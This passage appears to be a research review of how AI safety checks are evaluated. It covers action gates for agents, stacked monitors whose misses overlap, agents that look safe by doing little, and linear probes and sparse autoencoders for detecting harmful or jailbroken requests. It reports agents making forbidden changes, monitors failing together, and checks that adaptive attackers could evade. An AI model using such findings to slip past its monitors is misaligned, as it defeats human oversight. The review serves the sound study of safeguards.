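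The repeat makes it very unlikely that the gain came from a few lucky runs. But tripling the number of runs didn't narrow the interval, because the main uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks, and the repeat used the same 50. The repeat also doesn't show that the checks would help with other airline requests, especially since Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested them on this one task set. As an example of how much the choice of tasks matters, they report a gain of 30 points on eight tasks picked for being rich in forbidden actions.

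A check can change a run only by blocking something, so Reddy and colleagues split the tasks by whether any check did so.

| Tasks | Without checks | With checks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check fired (26 tasks) | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 points |
| No check fired (24 tasks) | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 points |

The overall gain is the weighted average of the two changes, 26/50 × 19.2 + 24/50 × 5.0 = 12.4. The first group supplies 25 of the 31 extra successes. The second group serves as a control because the checks did nothing there, so any change must come from chance or from how the groups were formed. The interval for its change runs from −5.0 to 14.2 points, which is consistent with no change. Equal improvement in both groups would have been a reason to suspect some other difference between the two conditions.

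The grouping is flawed because it depends on what happened in the runs with checks. If an agent happens to attempt nothing forbidden in those runs, its task goes into the second group and is also more likely to succeed. This would make the second group's gain look too large and the first group's too small. Researchers can avoid the problem by also running the checks silently in the ungated condition, so that the checks record what they would have blocked but let it through. Researchers can then split both conditions by the same rule.

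Reddy and colleagues also audited each check, including a fifth that they considered but left out. They compared each blocked action with the benchmark's correct solution to see whether the block was right. They also removed each check in turn from the set of five and measured the change in the success score.

| Check | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in score when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 100% | −2 |
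| Read before writing | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage rules | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy fares (left out) | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The audit found that the baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42, which was not visible in the overall gain of 12.4 points. Anyone deploying all four checks together would have blocked dozens of legitimate baggage changes for no benefit.

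Reddy and colleagues also conclude that the cancellation check produces almost all of the gain, because it is the only one whose removal lowers the score. The numbers support this less firmly. If one check produced a gain of about 12 points, removing it should lower the score by about 12, but the score fell by only 2. Part of the gap could be due to another check blocking some of the same actions. Removing the passenger check appeared to raise the score by 4, even though that check had made nine correct blocks and no wrong ones. Nine correct blocks are unlikely to do that much harm, so changes of this size are probably noise. Running each check alone, with enough repeats, would show which of them matter.

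The study has no control that blocks actions at the same rate, such as a random gate. Splitting the tasks by whether the gate fired can't replace one, because a random gate's effects would also appear only in tasks where it fired. The split suggests that blocking caused the gain, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on blocking the right actions. Being stopped may itself prompt an agent to reread the booking, and the explanation with each refusal gives it a further hint. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of the refusal from that of its explanation, or test a forceful prompt stating the same rules.

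The cancellation check has a perfect record, but if few of the tasks require a cancellation, a rule that refused every cancellation would also be right nearly every time. To show that the check does better than this rule, the audit would need to count the legitimate cancellations that the check allowed.

One task, in which the customer lies to get a cancellation, does provide good evidence of selection. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. A random gate would probably have let the cancellation through on a second try, and a reminder of the rule wouldn't help a model that has accepted the customer's false claims.

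### The same benchmark with a weaker check

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* used the same benchmark but had a language model check each proposed change. The model read a summary of the conversation and judged whether the policy allowed the change. If the model judged that it didn't, the agent could revise its request, but repeated refusals ended the conversation.

Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. In the airline tasks with gpt-4.1-mini, 11 pairs of runs had a forbidden change only without the gates and 4 only with them (p = 0.12). With the larger gpt-4.1, both counts were 9. In retail, gpt-4.1 succeeded only without the gates in 17 pairs and only with them in 4 (p = 0.03, or 0.24 after correcting for the study's eight tests).

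These comparisons, like the earlier one, are too imprecise to show whether the gates help or harm. The gate defect mentioned earlier could explain the retail tendency. The summary kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the order's status began at character 950, so the checking model never received it and rejected a legitimate change five times. About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, versus 28% of airline results. The study didn't measure how much of the retail difference this truncation explains.

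The gates also had very little to prevent in retail. Agents made forbidden changes in just 2 of 240 ungated runs, while every mistaken rejection could ruin a good run. Reddy and colleagues ran fixed checks on eight retail tasks and saw successes go from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that chance could easily explain. The retail tools already refuse many forbidden requests themselves, so adding no further checks is a hard baseline to beat.

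### Counting what the blocks did

Measuring only a gate's effect on success can also miss what its blocks do. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) studied a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. A language model sets purity targets every five minutes, and a conventional controller adjusts the flows to meet them. Before each new target takes effect, the gate runs a copy of the simulated plant 30 minutes ahead. If the target would break any of nine limits, the gate blocks it and restores the last target it accepted.

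Before the run, Rosenthal wrote that he expected the gate to block nothing and leave the control error unchanged under normal operating conditions. This held in two of five scenarios, and in one of those nothing disturbed the plant. In the other three, the gate blocked 110 of 120 proposals.

However, the control error stayed the same in one of those three scenarios and fell in the other two, from 0.198 to 0.061 and from 0.013 to 0.0069. The gate avoided a loss of accuracy by effectively switching the agent off. It accepted the agent's first target, which was the plant's normal specification, then blocked every later proposal and kept restoring that specification. The relevant baseline for these scenarios is therefore a gate that always intervenes, and the column did at least as well without the agent's later advice. This agrees with another part of the study, in which the agent's error was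 about ten times that of a conventional controller at holding the column steady against disturbances.

The gate blocked targets 590 times across all the gated runs, but that total alone would wrongly suggest that it averted 590 dangers. Rosenthal sorted the blocks by their effect. In 318 cases, the gate replaced a different target with the specification. In 221, it blocked the specification and replaced it with itself, which changed nothing. The other 51 ended the run because there was no accepted target to fall back on. Fifty of these came from a single operating point, where every run ended at the first step. The specification sat exactly on one of the safety limits, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation, which accounts for 534 of the 590 blocks.

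The gate limited the damage from one serious failure. In some runs the agent began to treat the column's drifting state as its new target, which made the drift worse. At the worst operating point, the gate cut the median error from 6.40 to 0.49. But Rosenthal also tried a simple baseline, adding one line to the prompt to remind the agent of the specification. This removed the cause of the failure, which went from 6 of 10 runs to none. Unlike the doubling from two passes to four, this difference is hard to attribute to chance (Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.01). Ten runs are few, though, and the prompt offers no guarantee against other failures.

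### Stacking several checks

Developers often place several checks in a row and assume that their miss rates multiply. If two independent checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they should miss 1%. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this assumption on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a check should block. The checks were a set of 174 text patterns and four language-model judges.

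Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If they failed independently, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, or in 29 cases. The text patterns alone missed 13.4%. The text patterns and one of these judges together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

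n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the share of harmful actions that every check misses, and g is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. On this scale, the second judge therefore added only about a third of the protection that a second independent layer would have added. Across all six pairs of judges, n ranged from 1.22 to 1.44. For the text patterns paired with one judge, it ranged from 1.86 to 2.09. In both ranges, a request for human review counts as a miss.

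Judges probably miss many of the same harmful actions partly because some are hard for any language model to recognise as harmful. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap this explains range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. The data therefore can't show how much comes from hard cases and how much from weaknesses the models share.

A value near 2 doesn't prove that the text patterns and the judges are independent, either. Yang had set a test for independence in advance, and no pair passed it. A high value also doesn't mean that a check is useful. A check that blocked 10% of actions at random would miss 90% of the harmful ones, but its errors would be unrelated to any judge's, so the pair would have an expected n of exactly 2. The formula also ignores false alarms, which accumulate because a harmless action has to pass every check.

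A check's own miss rate still matters. The text patterns missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two collections that their developers had used to write or extend them, but 53% in a third collection, which covered cloud systems and other topics outside the standard patterns. Adding patterns for cloud systems lowered their overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but didn't help a stack of three judges, because the judges had already caught every harmful action that the new patterns caught. None of these tests included an attacker who adapts to the checks, and such an attacker could look for actions that all of them miss.

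Yang also found five conclusions that changed depending on whether a judge's request for human review counted as a catch or a miss. The judges could ask for review instead of deciding, and one did so for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those requests count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. In all five cases, counting requests as catches favoured the judge that asked for review most often. The right choice depends on whether a person is available to do the reviewing.

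### When a check can't detect the failure

Failures can be counted only if a check can detect them. In *SWE-Prometheus*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked ten coding agents to improve the tests, documentation and maintenance of real software projects, then ran behaviour tests to see whether the changes had broken anything. To assess the tests, they inserted faults into the programs and recorded whether the tests caught them.

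The agents' changes appeared to break 13% of projects where the tests caught such faults, 8% where the tests missed them, and 0% where Wu and colleagues classed the tests as vacuous. The figures probably fell because poor tests let broken programs pass, not because the agents were safer on those projects. We would expect this pattern if the agents were equally careless everywhere. The evidence for the 0% figure is thin, though, since only three of the 60 projects had vacuous tests, and those projects may also have been harder to break.

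An agent can also look safe by doing very little. MiniMax-M3 broke none of 22 projects, but its average improvement was 0.057 on a scale where 1 means reaching the top score in every category. When Wu and colleagues submitted an empty change, which also breaks nothing, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.073.

A more demanding baseline was a fixed bundle of standard files, the same for every project, that included a test that can never fail. Across ten projects, the bundle scored 0.272 on average, higher than two of the ten agents. A slightly more selective bundle was also tried, and only two agents clearly beat the better of the two bundles on most of the projects. In one project, the test that can never fail passed while a separate code checker still reported 117 errors. The fixed bundle never improved the scores for installation or for the security of outside components, which depend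 more on evidence from running the software.

Rosenthal's gate has a similar weakness. It detected 100% of unsafe proposals, but the same simulation decided which proposals were unsafe, so a high score was almost guaranteed. The gate accepted the first steps of the agent's drift because each looked safe for the next 30 minutes. Rosenthal reports the 100% with this warning and doesn't present it as a success. The tau2-bench study found the problem in a language model that judged finished conversations. Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample, and the judge passed all 11, even when it had the policy document. None of the study's four main evaluators agreed with the human reviewers about policy compliance more often than a rule that always answers "compliant".

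*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes RiskGate, a system that would allow an agent's action only if its estimated ability to act correctly exceeds an estimate of hidden risk by a set margin. Marín and Chaudhary are open about having measured nothing, and their abstract leaves quantitative evaluation for later work. They compare the design with 11 agent failures that other researchers had documented, and rate its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. These ratings are their own judgements, and the worked examples use numbers that they chose.

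One table could still mislead a hurried reader because it lists parts of RiskGate beside reductions in behavioural drift of 52% to 82%. Marín and Chaudhary state in the caption and the text that these percentages come from another researcher's simulations of different methods. RiskGate's own effect is unknown, so the paper doesn't support counting it as either a success or a negative result.

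## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes, prompts and word counts

Checks on an agent's actions run only after the model has chosen what to do. A detector of harmful requests can work earlier, by reading the model's activations while it processes a request. A linear probe does this with almost no extra computation, but it needs labelled examples and may learn to rely on an irrelevant difference between the harmful and harmless ones. If every harmful example is a command and many harmless ones are questions, a probe can score well just by detecting question marks.

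Many researchers expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to help probes work better on unfamiliar requests, because SAE features often seem to match concepts that people can name. If harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, a probe that uses only the features for those concepts should have little room to exploit accidental patterns in its training data. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so researchers have compared SAEs with other methods on practical tasks.

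### The jailbreak test at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described one such test in a 2025 post. They had put much of their effort into SAEs. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text added to make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse.

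The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. Smith and colleagues added four jailbreaks to harmful requests. They also turned harmful-sounding text into harmless tasks, for example by asking how many words it contained. The out-of-distribution set used other datasets, two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and two new harmless tasks (repeating the text in capitals and listing synonyms for its key words). There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

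The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the requests are ranked, so the threshold a developer sets for blocking doesn't affect it.

An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. Probes built on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. SAE probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on validation data. But they did clearly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, where the team had expected them to beat it. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

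Part of the problem is that an SAE loses information when it rebuilds the activations from its features. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar data and 0.048 lower on out-of-distribution data. On the out-of-distribution data, the ordinary probe ranks about one pair of requests in 1,000 in the wrong order, and the probe on rebuilt activations about one in 20.

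This doesn't fully explain why the SAE probes generalised worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of them. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as neatly as real ones, in which case a probe using only a few features could still rely on the accidental ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes, and they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

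The SAE did help the team find superficial differences between the two classes, a benefit the scores don't show. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the classes appeared to respond to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while the harmful examples were all commands. The team removed such differences before training the final probes, which probably helped the linear probe too. They acknowledge that this tilts the comparison slightly against SAEs, though they think they could have found the differences in other ways.

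The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They say the probing result alone would not have been enough to justify this, but other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than baselines at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and clear wins were rare. They kept SAEs as a tool but suspect that the field has invested too much in them. On the narrower task of detecting harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B, their evidence clearly favours the linear probe.

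### A success that stronger comparisons removed

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, from one of those other groups, at first reported good results. In the title of their post, they described SAE probing as good for "absolutely something". They had collected more than 60 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it was spam. SAE probes beat the best of five ordinary methods in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets.

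A note at the top of the post now describes the results as "substantially more negative". The follow-up paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), instead tested whether adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods improves results, using 113 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers picked whichever of the five had the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options.

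SAE probes that win on 35% of datasets are useful only if you can tell in advance which datasets those are. The first post had already reported that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses in the same small-data settings.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not raise the average score when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or data has shifted, so for these cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe. The SAE probe was no better with up to half the labels flipped and worse on eight datasets with shifted test data.

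One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how a feature with a clear meaning can still fail. A single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The feature responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one. Its description was accurate, but the concept was narrower than the researchers wanted.

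Other apparent advantages shrank when the ordinary methods got the same opportunities as the SAE.

| Apparent advantage of SAEs | Comparison added | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Winning on about a third of datasets when examples are few | Picking methods on validation data, with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Winning on 19.6% of datasets by reading the whole text | A linear probe that also reads the whole text | 8.7% |
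| Revealing that AI-written texts in one dataset usually end in a full stop | Checking which text most activates an ordinary probe | The ordinary probe revealed it too |
| Revealing wrong labels in a grammar dataset | Inspecting the disagreements of an ordinary probe | The ordinary probe revealed them too |

The second row concerns a result from Anthropic, where researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token (a word or part of a word), and their SAE probes won on just 2.2% of datasets. Reading the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probe still saw only the last token. They therefore gave it a way to read everything:

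score = Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q) sum to 1

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The probe learns a direction q that sets each token's weight and a direction v that detects the concept. With this baseline added, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. The paper reports 60 datasets, but no whole number of wins out of 60 produces these percentages, whereas 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 produce all three. The stronger baseline may therefore have removed only about five SAE wins.

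The advantage of SAE probes with wrong labels disappeared in the paper, which used more datasets and a much narrower SAE than the earlier version and averaged scores instead of counting wins. Any of these changes could be responsible. Both versions compared SAE probes with logistic regression, so a new baseline does not explain the difference.

A majority vote of three language models judged 25% of the grammar dataset's labels wrong. On the full dataset with corrected labels, a single SAE feature and logistic regression were about equally accurate. The SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the sentences judged mislabelled, but that subset favours weak classifiers, because a classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would score 0% on it and a coin flip would score 50%.

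Kantamneni and colleagues still see practical benefits in SAEs. Public websites already offer descriptions of SAE features, and an SAE can show several patterns in a dataset where a probe finds only one. Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones tended to score slightly higher at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Prompts, finetuning and word counts

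*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested linear probes along with other simple alternatives to SAEs, including prompting, finetuning (training the model further) and counting words. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from published descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, some with the concept and some without. The test texts included hard cases, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

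For detection, each method had to say whether a text contained the concept. For steering, it had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

steering score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a method gets no credit for producing gibberish about the right subject. Each result below is an average over the layers tested.

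| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning (best variant, LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen on labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
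| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The two SAE rows show that much of the shortfall in detection came from choosing the wrong feature. Picking the feature that best separated the labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap to the linear probe. Wu and colleagues note that the published feature descriptions are often shallow, which partly explains the lower score. But picking features this way gives up the SAE's main convenience, that it needs no labelled data, and the result is still only level with word counts.

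The same choice did not improve steering. The mismatch between detecting a concept and producing it was even clearer for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors and nearly the worst at steering. Prompting was far ahead on steering, especially in the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and an SAE feature scored between 0.14 and 0.19.

Word counts look almost as good as probes in this table, but the test favored them. Wu and colleagues point out that text from a language model has statistical patterns that word counts can exploit. Half the test texts also contained the concept, a much higher share than in practice. When they added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% contained it, the gap between probes and word counts widened. In the earlier layer of the smaller model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for the linear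 probe and from 0.88 to 0.53 for word counts. The score for the SAE feature chosen by its description fell from 0.77 to 0.28.

### Do linear probes detect harm or wording?

Linear probes beat SAEs in all of these detection tests, but the probes may do little more than match words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes for harmful requests with naive Bayes, an old method that classifies a text by how often words and short phrases occur in each class. On held-out data from the same collections as the training data, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes scored 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%.

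The result is impressive for a word counter, but it is weak evidence that probes work the same way. Both methods score close to the maximum, so this test could hardly separate them even if one captured far more of the text's meaning. The result does show that the collections are too easy to be used to test whether a probe detects harm.

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models, with Alpaca as the harmless data and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful data. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 30.5% on harmful requests from HarmBench, which was not used in training. They conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

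These accuracies come from test sets with only one class. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on it is the share that the probe flags. A probe could rank every harmful request above every harmless one and still score 0% if its threshold were too high for the new data. A lower threshold would then classify every request correctly. So a low score on HarmBench doesn't show by itself that the probe can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

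Pairing it with a harmless set tells us more. Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on Dolly, a collection of harmless requests. Let r be the share of harmful requests that a probe flags and f the share of harmless ones. If we draw one request of each kind, there is a probability of f(1 − r) that the probe flags only the harmless one. In all such pairs the harmless request has the higher score, so they count against the ranking whatever the threshold. Similarly, the probe ranks a pair correctly whenever it flags only the harmful request. This gives limits on the AUROC:

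r(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − r)

| Model and harmful training data | HarmBench flagged | Dolly flagged | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 30.5% | 16.0% | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3-27b, BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 20.8% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-27b, ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.95 |

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. A random gate would flag equal shares on average, so these probes did worse than random at the thresholds used, though a few of the differences are small. Given these shares, the highest possible AUROC is between 0.83 and 0.95 across the 14 combinations, so resetting the threshold can't bring any of them to the 0.999 that Smith and colleagues reported. But the lowest possible AUROC is below 0.26 in every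 case, so the probes' rankings could be fairly good or terrible. Reporting AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly would have settled this.

A plain prompt did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues prompted three of the same models to judge whether requests were safe, the models classified every Dolly request and 96.5% to 99.5% of HarmBench requests correctly. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.965, higher than any of the 14 probes achieved. Prompting requires an extra run of the model for each request, whereas a probe reuses activations the model already computes.

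In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested more directly what the probes respond to. They used a language model to make harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these. After a further rewording that changed the form, they correctly passed 83% to 100%. The threshold stayed the same throughout, so the form of a request has a large effect on whether the probes flag it.

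The probes may still respond to content. They flagged nearly all of the original harmful requests, and the originals may well have scored higher than the harmless versions even where both passed the threshold. The training data also contained no harmless requests written like the harmful ones, so training didn't require the probes to separate form from harm.

This probably explains much of the conflict with the DeepMind result. Smith and colleagues removed formatting differences and trained their probes on harmless tasks that contained harmful-sounding text. Wang and colleagues paired existing datasets without changing them. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and HarmBench of commands, so a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions could easily learn a cue that is missing from HarmBench. The layer doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues got similarly poor results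 from middle and last layers. DeepMind's out-of-distribution set may also have been too easy to show what would make the probe fail, since the probe scored 0.999 on it.

Later work supports a position between the two. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes clearly beat word matching on prompts designed to defeat keywords, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, but a threshold that blocked 1% of one collection of ordinary instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in another. Both papers warn that thresholds don't transfer, so developers have to set them again on local data.

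The drop on new data also varies between models. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes for high-stakes conversations, a related but different target. On a new dataset, the probes' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.28, and the best score was 0.774. One type of probe scored 0.755 on that dataset, where other researchers had reached about 0.96 with the same type on a much larger model.

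*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) avoids the single-class problem by scoring the harmful prompts from each of 13 benchmarks against one shared pool of harmless prompts.

### Finding concepts nobody had named

The main defence of SAEs is that they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detection or steering. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that both of those tasks start with a concept the researcher has already named. Many methods can find or produce a named concept, but few alternatives to SAEs can list candidate concepts that nobody had specified.

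Their main example is finding what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines and select the features that best predict clicks. A language model then describes each selected feature, and the description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the study's baselines, which were the same method without the SAE, prompting a language model, topic models, and short word sequences. Human raters also found the SAE's hypotheses more helpful.

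An unreliable feature does less damage when researchers use SAEs to suggest hypotheses, because they can then label the headlines themselves and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature that misses half of the relevant headlines would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest a true hypothesis. Other studies have used SAEs to show that a model plans a rhyme before writing the line, and that people rating chatbot answers sometimes favoured toxic ones. Peng and colleagues also propose using SAEs to audit models for unwanted behaviour.

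The distinction fits the results well, but it was proposed after them, and Movva also led the headline study. Discovery needs strong baselines as much as detection does, including controls such as SAEs with random parts. Kantamneni and colleagues found the full-stop pattern with an ordinary probe once they looked for it. The argument is also of little use to a developer who wants to block harmful requests, since they already know the concept. Peng and colleagues accept that someone who cares mainly about known concepts may see no reason to put more work into SAEs.

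Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a different objection in a discussion of the DeepMind post, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested a claim about classifiers in general, that they generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts. A member of the DeepMind side replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against SAEs, whether the SAEs missed the concept or the model lacks it.

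Marks would prefer a test in which people read the feature descriptions and decide which features a classifier may use. This could help when no labelled data separate the right cue from a misleading one. In his own example, researchers stopped an occupation classifier from using gender as a cue, without using gender labels. He concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well there, so the task was easier than he had thought.

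Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of such a test, with a language model in place of the human reader. The model ranked eight features by their relevance to the task, and the researchers dropped the less relevant ones. On two of three tasks with shifted data, this raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. Three tasks are too few to judge the idea, but irrelevant features don't seem to be the main reason these SAE probes failed.

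Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 20 because the ordinary methods did best there, which may also have disadvantaged SAEs. A concept might correspond to one clear feature at one layer and be spread over many at another. A linear probe can add up many weak signals, but a probe limited to a few features can't. A fairer design would use validation data to choose the layer for each method separately.

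Judging by the AxBench scores, choosing a better layer for the SAE probably wouldn't reverse the result. Even with features chosen on labelled examples, the SAE's best detection score at any layer was 0.924, while the linear probe's worst was 0.933. But AxBench tested only two layers in each model and averaged the scores over 500 concepts, so choosing a layer separately for each concept could still help.

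### Choosing features by what they do

Among the replies, better feature selection has the most direct experimental support. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to something in the input from features that change the output. Few features do both. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which tends to find the first kind, but steering needs features that change the output. This would explain why better detection did not lead to better steering in AxBench.

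Arad and colleagues give each feature an output score. They feed the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), strongly amplify the feature, and measure how much this raises the probability of the words associated with it. They discard features with low scores. The table compares their results on the larger AxBench model with those of Wu and colleagues.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
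|---|---|---|
| SAE, as measured by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without the filter, as measured by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores from Wu and colleagues. But Arad and colleagues' own SAE scores were already much higher before filtering, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the language model that judges the answers is unstable. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, filtering multiplies the result by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Filtered SAE features are competitive with other methods that work on activations, but prompting still scores about twice as high.

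The filtered average also includes only concepts whose features passed, whereas Wu and colleagues scored every method on all the concepts. Someone who wants to steer towards a discarded concept has no feature to use. In another experiment by Arad and colleagues, even a much looser threshold removed about 60% of features. A fair comparison would score prompting on the same surviving concepts, or count the discarded ones as failures.

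The later paper *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. *From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for the concepts that filters discard by plotting the steering score against coverage, the share of concepts a filter keeps. Its filter uses a language model's descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. On 500 concepts in the smaller Gemma model, the area under the curve with this filter was 30.5% larger than with the output-score filter and 23.2% larger than with no filter.

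If both percentages refer to the same area, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. This result covers only one layer of one model, which isn't the model Arad and colleagues used for their AxBench scores, but it suggests that the filter's benefit may not carry over when coverage counts. The new filter's 23.2% improvement is also small in absolute terms. It raises the score from 0.140 without a filter to about 0.17, while prompting scored 0.731 for the same model and layer in AxBench.

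## Random features and random directions as controls

Comparing an SAE with probes and prompts shows whether the SAE is the best tool for a task, but not whether its features correspond to anything in the model. Researchers can test that with a control that keeps everything about the method except the part they think matters. For an SAE, the control is a second SAE of the same size, trained on the same data, with some of its directions left random. For a steering vector, it is a random direction added at the same layer, and for a gate, it is a random gate with the same budget.

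If the control scores as well as the real method, the part researchers removed can't explain the score. This holds only if the control really lacks that part and the test can show a difference.

### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as those features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each set to the correct number of features. They then compared every true feature with the closest direction each SAE had learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

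Researchers often judge SAEs by explained variance, which is 1 if the SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered only 7% to 9%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the task was possible, but BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

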